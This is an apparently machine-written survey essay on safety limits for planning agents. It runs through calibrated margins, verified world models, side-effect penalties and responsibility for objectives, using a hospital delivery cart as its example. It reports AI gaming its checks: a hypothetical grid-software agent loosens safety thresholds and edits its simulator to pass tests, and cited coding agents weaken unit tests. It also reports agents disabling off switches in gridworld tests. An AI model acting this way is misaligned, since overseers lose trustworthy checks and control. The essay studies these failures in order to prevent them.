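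*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for parking. The system converts latent predictions into physical positions and puts a calibrated tube around them. It keeps a stretch of the plan only if the vehicle could stop safely at the end of it. The system never broke a limit in 288 simulated trials, and it parked successfully in 84% of trials with a car, 82% with a tractor and trailer, and 99% with a car in a photorealistic car park. Without the shield, the tractor and trailer broke a limit in 34% of trials. With the shield but no margins, vehicles broke limits in both of the simpler simulations. A version that gave plans a large penalty for predicted collisions, instead of ruling them out, broke limits in 12.5% to 42% of trials. Zero violations in 288 trials is strong evidence, though it is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

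Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner". They measured errors on the recorded actions of experts and controllers, but the vehicle carries out plans chosen by a search. If a margin covers 95 of every 100 ordinary routes, a planner that compares 100 routes will find about five with larger errors, and may choose one of them because the error makes it look good. The guarantee requires the chosen plan to be exchangeable with the calibration data, and the search gives a reason to doubt that it is. Nath and colleagues make the same kind of assumption and support it by collecting calibration data from varied, representative runs. Kim and colleagues also assume that obstacles stay still during a plan, but patients move.

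Limits can also fail when the model correctly predicts a violation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) required every step of a plan to keep a simulated robot clear of hazards. In the main comparison, 21% of episodes still ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two sampling planners, a difference that could be due to chance. Between 93% and 98% of the violations followed a plan that had failed the safety test in the model. A violation followed within the planning horizon on 4 in 10,000 steps when the plan passed the test, compared with 3 in 100 when it failed. When the planner found no safe plan, the robot had no fallback and carried out an unsafe one.

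Younger's safety test identified bad plans much better than the scores Tian and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that Younger's robot measures its distance to hazards directly, and the safety test learns from those measurements. The robot also replans after every step, which gives errors less time to grow.

Wider margins did not always help. On the task with fewer obstacles, increasing the margin from zero to half a metre cut violations from 57% to 7% of episodes, though the robot also achieved less. On the more crowded task, a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres cut violations from 37% to 13%, but half a metre raised them to 43%. Younger found that the planner more often had no safe plan nearby when the margin was wide. A hospital cart with a wide margin might have the same trouble in a busy corridor, unless stopping is safe there.

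### Proofs about a modelled world

Guaranteed Safe AI aims for stronger assurance than a margin estimated from samples. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee might be an upper bound on the probability of violating it. The world model doesn't have to be a learned network or describe everything, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

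The specification for the hospital cart could be that it must stop before anyone reaches it. Suppose the cart needs one second and half a metre to stop, and in the world model people move at up to 2 metres per second. A person could cover 2 metres while the cart brakes, so the verifier can prove that the cart is safe if it brakes whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres. Unlike a test on sampled trips, this proof covers every path a person could take at up to that speed, including the ones a search would find.

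The proof does not cover a child who runs at 4 metres per second, because the model's assumptions do not include one. A more powerful verifier would not help, since a verifier can check only that the conclusion follows from the model, not that the model describes the ward.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that the model overestimate the possible effects where this is feasible. If the hospital assumes that people move at up to 6 metres per second, the proof covers the child, but the cart must brake for anyone within 6.5 metres, so it would hardly move on a busy ward. Younger's buffer involves the same trade-off.

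Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a British research programme on mathematical assurance for AI. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she accepts that everything depends on the specifications and assumptions. She argues that people should focus their auditing on these, using tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions. While the system runs, a monitor would also compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and report anomalies that might affect safety.

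Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes making this comparison continuously. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the robot has too little experience of it. The agent would keep estimating how far it can trust its model in each place, and would plan less far ahead or collect more data where trust is low. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

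These replies improve on trusting a neural network. A safety engineer can read "people move at up to 2 metres per second" and object to it, but would find it much harder to spot an error in millions of learned weights. Auditors can still miss an assumption, though, and a monitor needs time to act. If the monitor first detects the running child 3 metres away and the cart needs one second to stop, the child can cover 4 metres in that second and reach the cart while it is still moving.

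### The UK programme's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

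In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that progress in AI had led it to stop selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. The programme expected many of the capabilities it wanted to fund to arrive soon anyway, and thought it would probably choose no team. It moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

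Cybersecurity is now the main application of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose web page lists eight projects that will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery, but is letting the first-round projects finish. It attributed the cancellation to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty modelling the physical world.

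The change still matters for planning agents, because a proof about software can use the code itself as a large part of its model, which leaves less room for the model to be wrong. Success with software would show that AI can produce proofs at scale, but would provide little evidence about carts, patients and forklifts.

### Searching harder against a fixed limit

An experiment could settle much of the dispute by keeping the world model, the limit and the margin fixed while increasing the number of plans the planner compares per decision from 10 to 100, 1,000 and then 10,000. The machine would carry out the chosen plans, and instruments that do not rely on the world model would count the breaches. If the margin is set to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% and the measured rate stays within that at every level of search, the limit holds even when the planner chooses among many plans. If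 the rate rises above 5%, the guarantee holds only for planners that search less.

The experimenters should repeat the runs in conditions that the calibration data lack, such as a wet floor or a running child. They should count breaches separately according to whether the model had predicted that the plan would stay within the limit, because Younger's results suggest a missing fallback and those of Tian and colleagues suggest false forecasts. They should also count completed tasks, since a cart that never moves breaks no limit. About 300 trials without a breach would show, with 95% confidence, that the breach rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, which is practical in simulation but slow in a hospital.

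Tian et al. varied the length of the search but set no safety limit. Nath et al. and Kim et al. set limits but kept the search effort fixed in their main comparisons. All three teams worked with LeWM or models built on it, and two used the same cube simulator, so researchers could already vary search effort under a safety limit in simulation.

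## What happens when a harm is left out

Suppose the hospital cart can also take route C, which takes 40 seconds and has no risk of a bump. The route runs through a sterile room, and nobody thought to tell the cart to stay out. If a bump counts as 600 seconds of delay, the totals are 120 seconds for route A, 90 for route B and 40 for route C. A 5% limit on bump risk also permits route C, with or without a safety margin. Every planner whose limits cover only bumps takes it, even with perfect predictions. The cart may correctly predict that its wheels will carry bacteria to the operating table, but neither its objective nor its constraints account for contamination.

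The hospital would have objected if anyone had asked, so no one intended the harm. Leaving out a harm can easily determine what an agent does. In the cube experiment, the agent with no rules usually pushed the cube through the forbidden cell because the direct path ran through it.

Two theoretical papers give conditions under which a strong optimiser leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing, even though its objective covers most of what they want.

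### Three goods and an objective that counts two

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several goods. People always want more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The agent's objective counts only some of the goods, and it keeps improving its score until it can do no better. The paper proves that if the agent settles in a final state, every good the objective omits is at its lowest possible level.

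Suppose the hospital has nine units of effort to divide among fast delivery, avoiding bumps and hygiene. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of effort on one of them adds less value than the one before. The objective counts only delivery and avoiding bumps.

| Delivery | Avoiding bumps | Hygiene | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
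| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.85 | 3.85 | 1.3 | 3.92 | 5.06 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The agent helps at first, because the hospital was putting too much effort into hygiene. The true value is highest when effort is divided equally. Beyond that point the agent's score keeps rising while the true value falls, and once hygiene drops below about 1.3 units, the hospital is worse off than at the start. The agent keeps shifting effort from hygiene to delivery until no hygiene remains, because each shift raises its score. The general proof uses the same reasoning.

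The result assumes that the objective never changes, that more of a counted good always raises the score, and that the agent can turn any omitted good into a counted one. Route C fits these assumptions, since the cart saves time but worsens hygiene. An omitted rule about the cart's colour would not fit, because breaking it saves no time.

The final loss in this example is only 16%, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. At least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world too far in any direction must make the resulting state either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition. Square roots can't illustrate this because they aren't defined for negative amounts. Suppose instead that hygiene can go negative, since a cart can spread bacteria as well as fail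 to remove them, and that an amount $x$ of each good is worth $-2^{-x}$. The hospital then starts at −0.53. It ends at about −1.1 if hygiene can fall no lower than 0, at −32 if it can fall to −5, and at −1,024 if it can fall to −10.

An omission is more serious when the agent can do more harm to whatever its objective leaves out. One cart can infect some patients, but an agent that planned the hospital's purchasing and building work could do far more damage with the same omission.

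Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The agent could leave every omitted good unchanged. This is safe, but it achieves nothing in the example, because with hygiene fixed at 5, the remaining 4 units are already divided as well as possible between the other two goods. Alternatively, people could keep updating the objective so that it always counts the goods where an extra unit is worth most. At the start those are delivery and avoiding bumps, so the original objective is right until the division is equal, and then people should stop the agent.

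Updating the agent's objective provably keeps improving matters if the agent wastes nothing, doesn't obstruct the updates, and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If a nurse sees the cart leaving the sterile room, the hospital can add a rule that day, but the cart may have made hundreds of trips if the first sign is an infection two weeks later. If the agent might waste resources without limit, the best worst-case choice is to switch it off immediately. The method also requires people to know how much they value every good, including those outside the current objective, so it suits a good that is hard to measure better than a harm nobody has thought of.

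### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* asks how much information about people's preferences an objective needs to contain. It calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. Its definition of catastrophe relies on two agents that know nothing about what people want:

- One also knows nothing about its environment. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The best average result from such ignorance is $V_0$.
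- The other knows its environment perfectly and maximises a score that has nothing to do with people's wishes. It might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Its best average result is $\overline V$, with standard deviation $\overline\sigma$.

A catastrophe is an average result below a threshold $V^{\dagger}$, which lies between $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. An agent that causes one is therefore worse than a useless agent.

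Let $r^*$ be people's true preferences and $\hat r$ the objective. The theorem says that an agent that knows its environment and maximises $\hat r$ can avoid catastrophe only if

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\middle\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the objective contains about the preferences. On the right, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability $V^{\dagger}$ and the other with probability $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$. This difference grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. A capable agent that tries to achieve a given outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p$ is the largest such probability across all outcomes. If $p$ is one in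 a million, most outcomes will be impossible, so the objective needs something like a list of a million acceptable ones to be reasonably sure of including one that the agent can reach.

The bound can be very large or trivial. With $V^{\dagger}=0.5$, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2=0.001$ and $p=10^{-6}$, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For a coding agent, the paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

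The theorem also assumes that people's preferences about different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. But someone who objects to a cart in one sterile room will object to a cart in another. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that people value equally, and $p$ then refers to achieving any outcome in a group. The paper argues that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones such as "the cart delivered the medicines and stayed out of the sterile room", which a competent cart can nearly always achieve. If a few broad groups captured what people care about, $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would shrink to 4 bits. How much concern the theorem justifies therefore depends largely on how far human values generalise.

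The paper's main example is a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both scores improve, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An engineer who spotted this could easily forbid it, but the paper raises the concern that there are too many such strategies to find and forbid in advance.

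Under the theorem's conditions, an agent is dangerous because it is competent. An agent taking random actions would struggle to get a single code change accepted. The paper's result that a limited agent can make good use of a flawed objective applies to an agent that is penalised for departing from uninformed behaviour. The proof shows that a suitable objective and penalty exist, however little information the designer can supply, but it doesn't show how to find them.

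### Harms missing from the world model

When people write a planning model by hand, they usually write the goal along with it, so the two fit together. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that this no longer holds when the model is learned. A person who sets a goal for a model they didn't build may not know which features it includes or what those features refer to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Building a model by hand may also force someone to think about possible harms, such as a robot breaking a vase in its way.

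The hardest problem they list arises when the model cannot represent the harm. Suppose engineers trained the cart's world model to predict only travel time and bumps. If a sterile corridor and an ordinary one take equally long and are equally empty, the encoder may give both the same latent state $z$. Any cost $C(z)$ the hospital later adds for entering sterile areas will then be the same in both corridors, so the planner can't avoid the sterile one without also avoiding the ordinary one.

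Wang and colleagues identify a family of models where this is a particular risk. MuZero, which plans by tree search, predicts rewards and the value of positions without reconstructing what it observes. The rewards and tasks used in training largely determine what information such a model keeps. Engineers sometimes also remove features irrelevant to reward so that a model doesn't waste capacity on a changing background, and this could remove information about a hazard too.

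Models that predict whole scenes are more likely to contain the sterile room, and Klassen and colleagues see an opportunity in this. In one of their earlier hand-built examples, a robot truck whose only goal is to reach a factory leaks oil that blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model tracks which squares are oily, a planner can count how many of the animals' possible goals its plan would make unreachable, and clean a few squares to reduce the number. It could not do this if the model left out the oil.

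For route C, the hospital could more simply retrain the encoder on images labelled as sterile or ordinary, or block the room on a map that doesn't depend on the latent state. Either way, someone must first notice the harm. A late correction is easier with a general-purpose world model, like the ones LeCun wants, than with a model trained for one task, though the general-purpose model may still leave out whatever was rare in its training data.

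### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also penalise an agent for changing the world in ways its task doesn't require, without listing the changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state $s$ with a baseline $s'$, such as the state if the agent had done nothing. Their measure is

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\bigr),$$

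where $R(s;y)$ runs from 0 to 1 and gives how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $y$. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to the states in $S$.

Suppose the cart's model records whether the room is sterile, and the cart can't clean the room. The room is sterile in half of the model's states. After the cart contaminates the room, it can no longer reach any of those states, so $d$ = 0.5. With a weight of 200 seconds, route C gets a penalty of 100 seconds, which brings its total to 140 seconds, so the cart takes route B. The penalty applies even though the objective doesn't mention sterility, because the model tracks it.

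Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them. For action $a$ in state $s$, the agent maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

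where $Q_i$ is the best total reward it could get on auxiliary goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight. An agent that breaks expensive equipment loses the ability to pursue many goals, probably including the one its designers should have written. Gains count as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on costs it no abilities.

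Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a different behavior to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, undoing the agent's own rescue of a vase, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The planning version passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used their baseline and their way of counting gains. The method worked with as few as five random goals. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the run and left the agent unable to pursue anything else.

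*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, while a hidden score measured how much it disturbed green cells. With the penalty based on one automatically generated auxiliary goal, the agent caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% as many side effects on the four tasks as an agent without the penalty. It collected at least as much reward on three of them. When the penalty's weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

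The choice of baseline has caused more problems than the formulas. Krakovna and colleagues found the first two failures below in their experiments, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the third.

| The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| How it was at the start | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
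| How it would be if the agent had never acted | It saves a vase from falling, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| How it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It leaves a door open and lets the wind break a vase, because closing the door brings no benefit |

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline for judging an agent's effects. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a penalty based on that comparison would ignore coffee spilt in the car, since the crash would have spilt it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that a better world model can make the penalty less useful. Almost any action changes countless details of the future, including the weather. If an agent predicts them all, every action will be heavily penalised and the agent will do nothing. Its designers can lower the penalty's weight, but the agent may then cause real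 harm. To separate harms from harmless or welcome changes, the designers have to say what is valuable, which brings back the specification problem.

These measures also miss harms that close off few options for the agent. If a cart's camera records a patient undressing, the cart can still reach nearly every state it could reach before. Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider feasible only in small grid worlds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of a similar penalty during use until bad outcomes occur at a chosen rate, but this works only if somebody recognises the bad outcomes.

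### Limits that a model could infer

Perhaps designers don't need to list every harm, because a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has presumably learned that carts should stay out of sterile rooms. Klassen and colleagues expected untrained users to assume that a planner would use common sense about harms they hadn't listed, and suggested giving planners a store of knowledge about social norms. A language model could now serve as that store by listing, before each trip, what the staff might object to. The planner would treat the list as constraints.

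This reply is also relevant to the information theorem, because the bound counts information about preferences from any source. An objective based on a library of human text could contain far more of this information than a designer could write. It might easily meet a requirement of half a megabyte, but no existing text would be enough if the requirement were a billion terabytes.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. AssistanceZero acted on unstated wishes when it removed misplaced blocks in Minecraft, but it learned to do so from simulated games, not from general knowledge. The Gemini model learned to write tests for its own code that were far too easy, although its knowledge of programming was probably enough to predict that nobody wants such tests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also cites 2026 reports of coding agents that modified unit tests to improve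 their benchmark scores.

The coding results suggest that an agent can have information about a limit and still violate it. Information about hygiene in a world model doesn't affect the planner's choices until someone connects it to the objective or the constraints. Using a language model to write the constraints would make that connection, but a thorough search might then find plans that the language model wrongly accepts. Inverse reward design avoids relying on a language model by treating anything absent from the designer's examples as possibly harmful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this method still assumes the written reward was correct for those examples. It therefore wouldn't help if the designer had trained the cart in a hospital with a sterile room and forgotten to include the room in the reward.

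### A test with hidden limits

The experiments with AssistanceZero and Gemini did not measure how often an agent respects an ethical limit that its designers left out. To measure this, a hospital's staff could agree on 20 limits for a simulated cart and give the builders only 15. Testers would keep the other five secret and score every trip against all 20. SafeLife already tests agents this way with one hidden harm, disturbing green cells.

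The testers should then make the planner more capable, by having it compare more routes and look further ahead, while keeping the 15 known limits the same. If the harm from the hidden five stays small, the hospital can fix omissions as they appear. If the harm keeps growing until the cart does worse than if it had stayed parked, the theorems describe a real danger. Running the test with both a task-only world model and a general one would show how much of the harm comes from things the model can't represent. The testers could also use these runs to compare a side-effect penalty with constraints written by a language model.

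Both theorems assume that the objective never changes, so a second round should let staff watch the cart and add rules when they notice a problem. The testers would measure how much harm occurs before each new rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves open when such updating is enough to prevent a catastrophe. A language model could supply familiar limits from its training data, so some of the hidden limits should be specific to the hospital, such as a corridor that staff keep clear for one patient with a weak immune system.

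## Who chooses the objective, and who answers for a harmful one

The hospital cart entered the sterile room because of an oversight. In other cases, someone knows about a harm and decides how much of it to accept, and then it matters who makes that decision.

Suppose the cart has an "urgent" button that triples the weight of time. Route A takes 60 seconds and has a 10% risk of a bump, which the objective counts as another 60 seconds, for a total of 120. Route B totals 90, all of it travel time, so the cart normally takes B. When a nurse presses the button, A totals 3 × 60 + 60 = 240 and B totals 3 × 90 = 270, so the cart takes A, and it hits a patient. The nurse didn't choose the factor of three or decide that a bump counts as 600 seconds. She may not have known that she was accepting a 10% chance of hitting someone to save half a minute. The developer chose both numbers, the hospital enabled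 the button, and no law limited the risk.

### Five people and one route

In LeCun's design, the developer makes the final decisions about safety because no one else can change the intrinsic cost. This lets the developer test a single cost function thoroughly, and it prevents a tired nurse from switching it off. But every hospital that buys the cart would have to accept one company's judgment of how bad a bump is, even if it disagreed.

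An engineer has to turn a rule such as "Do not endanger patients" into a number, which might be a 5% limit on risk per trip, per patient or per day. In the cube experiment, the choice of interpretation changed measured compliance by up to 32.3 percentage points. Engineers often make this choice by default, since a planner can't run without a number and they know what the planner can measure. The people affected rarely see the choice, so a hospital should at least ask for it in writing.

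The hospital is the operator. It knows its wards, already has a duty of care to its patients, and can compare the cart's accidents with those of its porters. It also saves money when deliveries are fast. When LeCun and Manyika discussed who would direct AI systems in science, LeCun said people "will still be their boss", even if the systems are better at solving individual problems. In a hospital, though, the manager, the nurse and the patient may each want something different from the cart.

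The nurse, as the user, may be the only one who knows that a patient needs a drug within a minute. Someone who set a limit a year earlier couldn't have known this, which is a good reason to give her an urgent button. But most of the risk falls on whoever is in the corridor, so her consent is not enough. She can still reasonably choose the volume of the cart's beep without asking anyone.

A legislator can represent the patient in the corridor, who neither bought the cart nor pressed the button. A law can also bind every manufacturer, so a careful company doesn't lose sales to a reckless one. But laws take years to pass and tend to use words such as "safe", which the engineer must again turn into a number.

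Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want the machine to help choose the objective too. They think Russell improved on fixed objectives by having machines find out what people want, but did not go far enough, because people sometimes want things that are not good. They think an intelligent machine should respond to reasons for and against an end, even one its owner wants. This would help if the owner's aim were cruel, but one of the same five people would still have to judge whether the machine reasons well about ends. Wright and Sparks also accept that machines may never have the freedom that Kant thought virtue requires, so a machine that helped choose the objective presumably could not take the blame for it.

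### Fair terms for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles people could accept as fair despite disagreeing about values, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. These disagreements are often reasonable, and a machine built on one group's values would impose them on everyone else. He discusses three ways to look for such principles.

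One way to choose an objective is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Nearly everyone on the ward would agree that the cart must not injure patients for convenience. Such agreement can support a constraint, but it probably can't determine whether a bump should count as 600 seconds or 6,000.

Another approach is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Route A saves 30 seconds per trip but causes a collision with someone on one trip in ten, so each person hit corresponds to 300 seconds of waiting saved. People who might turn out to be the nurse, the patient waiting for medicine or the patient in the corridor would probably reject that trade for a routine delivery, but might accept it for a drug that could save a life. They would therefore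 favour an urgent button that only certain deliveries can use.

The third approach is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure. This can produce a number, but someone must first decide who votes. Patients leave after a few days, while staff stay for years. A majority of healthy people might also accept risks that fall mainly on the frail.

The three methods can give different answers and, as Wright and Sparks might object, a fair procedure can still approve a bad principle. Gabriel's argument is more useful for ruling out bad ways of choosing. For example, having access to the code doesn't entitle a developer to decide how much risk strangers should bear.

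### A driving profile that rolled past stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes this "rolling stop" function, which let a car go through an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The driver first had to enable it in the profile settings of the Full Self-Driving Beta software. The car then rolled through only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, had sufficient visibility, and every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

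Tesla's engineers knew the rule and deliberately replaced "stop" with a list of conditions under which the car did not have to stop. The driver chose whether to use the exception by selecting Assertive mode instead of Chill or Average, according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system*.

Tesla met the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to recall 53,822 vehicles. It used a software update to disable the function that let the cars roll through stop signs. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the problem a defect related to motor vehicle safety. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000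 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022).

Musk's defense had some merit, since many human drivers do the same, the conditions resemble what a careful driver would check, and Tesla knew of no crash or injury. But the permitted speed was nearly three times the one he mentioned. The recall report also doesn't give the number of rolling stops, so the lack of known crashes is weak evidence that they were safe. More importantly, most of the conditions depended on what the car detected. A complete stop gives a cyclist some protection even when the cameras have missed her, and the exception removed that protection in exactly those cases, although she had not chosen the Assertive profile.

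Although drivers chose the profile, the manufacturer had to remove the function from every affected car, whichever profile the owner used. But removing a deliberate exception did not guarantee that the cars would obey the rule. A year later, regulators pressed Tesla into recalling 362,758 vehicles with the same driving system, and failure to come to a complete stop was again among the problems cited, according to Fortune's *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving beta* (2023).

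### A toxicity term with its sign reversed

A small edit to an objective can make an agent seek the harm it was meant to avoid. If someone reverses the sign of the cart's bump term, route A totals 60 − 60 = 0 seconds and route B still totals 90. A route with a 50% risk that also takes 60 seconds totals −240, so the cart chooses it over both. The world model hasn't changed, but the cart now uses its accurate predictions to find routes where it is more likely to hit people.

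Drug-discovery researchers demonstrated this danger in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022). Their software normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. They changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 harmful molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that the demonstration therefore showed how easily such a system can be redirected, but not how toxic the molecules were.

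The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld operational details. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a wake-up call for users of AI in drug discovery. *Public health round-up* reported that in September 2022 the World Health Organization launched a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, covering both accidents and deliberate misuse. The WHO asked leaders to govern research that could be used for harm, but the framework was not specific to AI. Later proposals address the models themselves. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that, before deploying a model, developers should test it for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, so that they have time to add safeguards. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* discusses weighing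 risks and benefits at an earlier stage.

These measures can limit who gets a dangerous system, but they would not stop someone who already has an editable copy from changing its objective. LeCun's immutable cost has the same limitation, since the developer and anyone who obtains the code can still rewrite it. Whoever deliberately reverses a safety term is plainly responsible for what follows, but it is less clear how much blame belongs to a company that made the change easy.

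### Does anyone deserve the blame?

Some people hold that responsibility always stays with the people who build and run a system. A cart has no money to pay compensation and no reputation to protect, and punishing it would deter nobody. If its makers could blame what it learned, they would have less reason to test it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, takes this position on AI companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that the government would not give them a "liability shield".

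The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it can be unfair to hold people responsible for machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and have enough control over it. The maker of a lift with fixed rules can meet both conditions. But when a machine keeps changing its own behaviour in use, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to intervene in time. Nobody then deserves the blame. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, so he expected it to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

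One reply is that anyone who chooses to release an unpredictable machine takes a predictable risk. A hospital that buys a cart knowing it will learn routes nobody has checked can foresee that there will be accidents, even if it can't foresee which ones. This reply works well when someone ignored the risk, but less well when everyone took reasonable care and the benefits justified using the machine.

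Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people negotiate who is responsible for a technology as they develop it. Before the cart makes its first trip, a contract could make the developer responsible for the penalty that the objective assigns to a bump, the hospital for the map, and the nurse for using the urgent button only in emergencies. Such a contract would prevent some disputes, but the strongest party may write it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over an automated system. A nurse who pressed the button without seeing the risk could easily be blamed in this way.

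### A definition of blame for planning agents

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) gives exact conditions under which an agent's plan makes the agent blameworthy. In its model, several agents each follow a plan, and the plans together determine what happens. A value is a statement about the whole course of events, such as "nobody ever takes another child's toy". Values are ranked by priority, so no number of minor ones can outweigh a major one.

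Write $\pi$ for the agent's plan, $\sigma$ for the plans of everyone else, and $(\pi,\sigma)\models\omega$ if the two together satisfy the value $\omega$. The agent is *passively* blameworthy for $\omega$ if

$$\exists\sigma:\quad (\pi,\sigma)\not\models\omega\ \ \text{and}\ \ (\pi',\sigma)\models\omega\ \text{ for some other plan }\pi'.$$

In words, the others might act in a way that leads to a breach which the agent could have prevented by acting differently. The agent is *actively* blameworthy if

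$$\forall\sigma:\ (\pi,\sigma)\not\models\omega,\quad\text{although}\quad (\pi',\sigma')\models\omega\ \text{ for some }\pi',\sigma'.$$

Here the agent's plan guarantees the breach whatever the others do, even though the breach was avoidable at the start.

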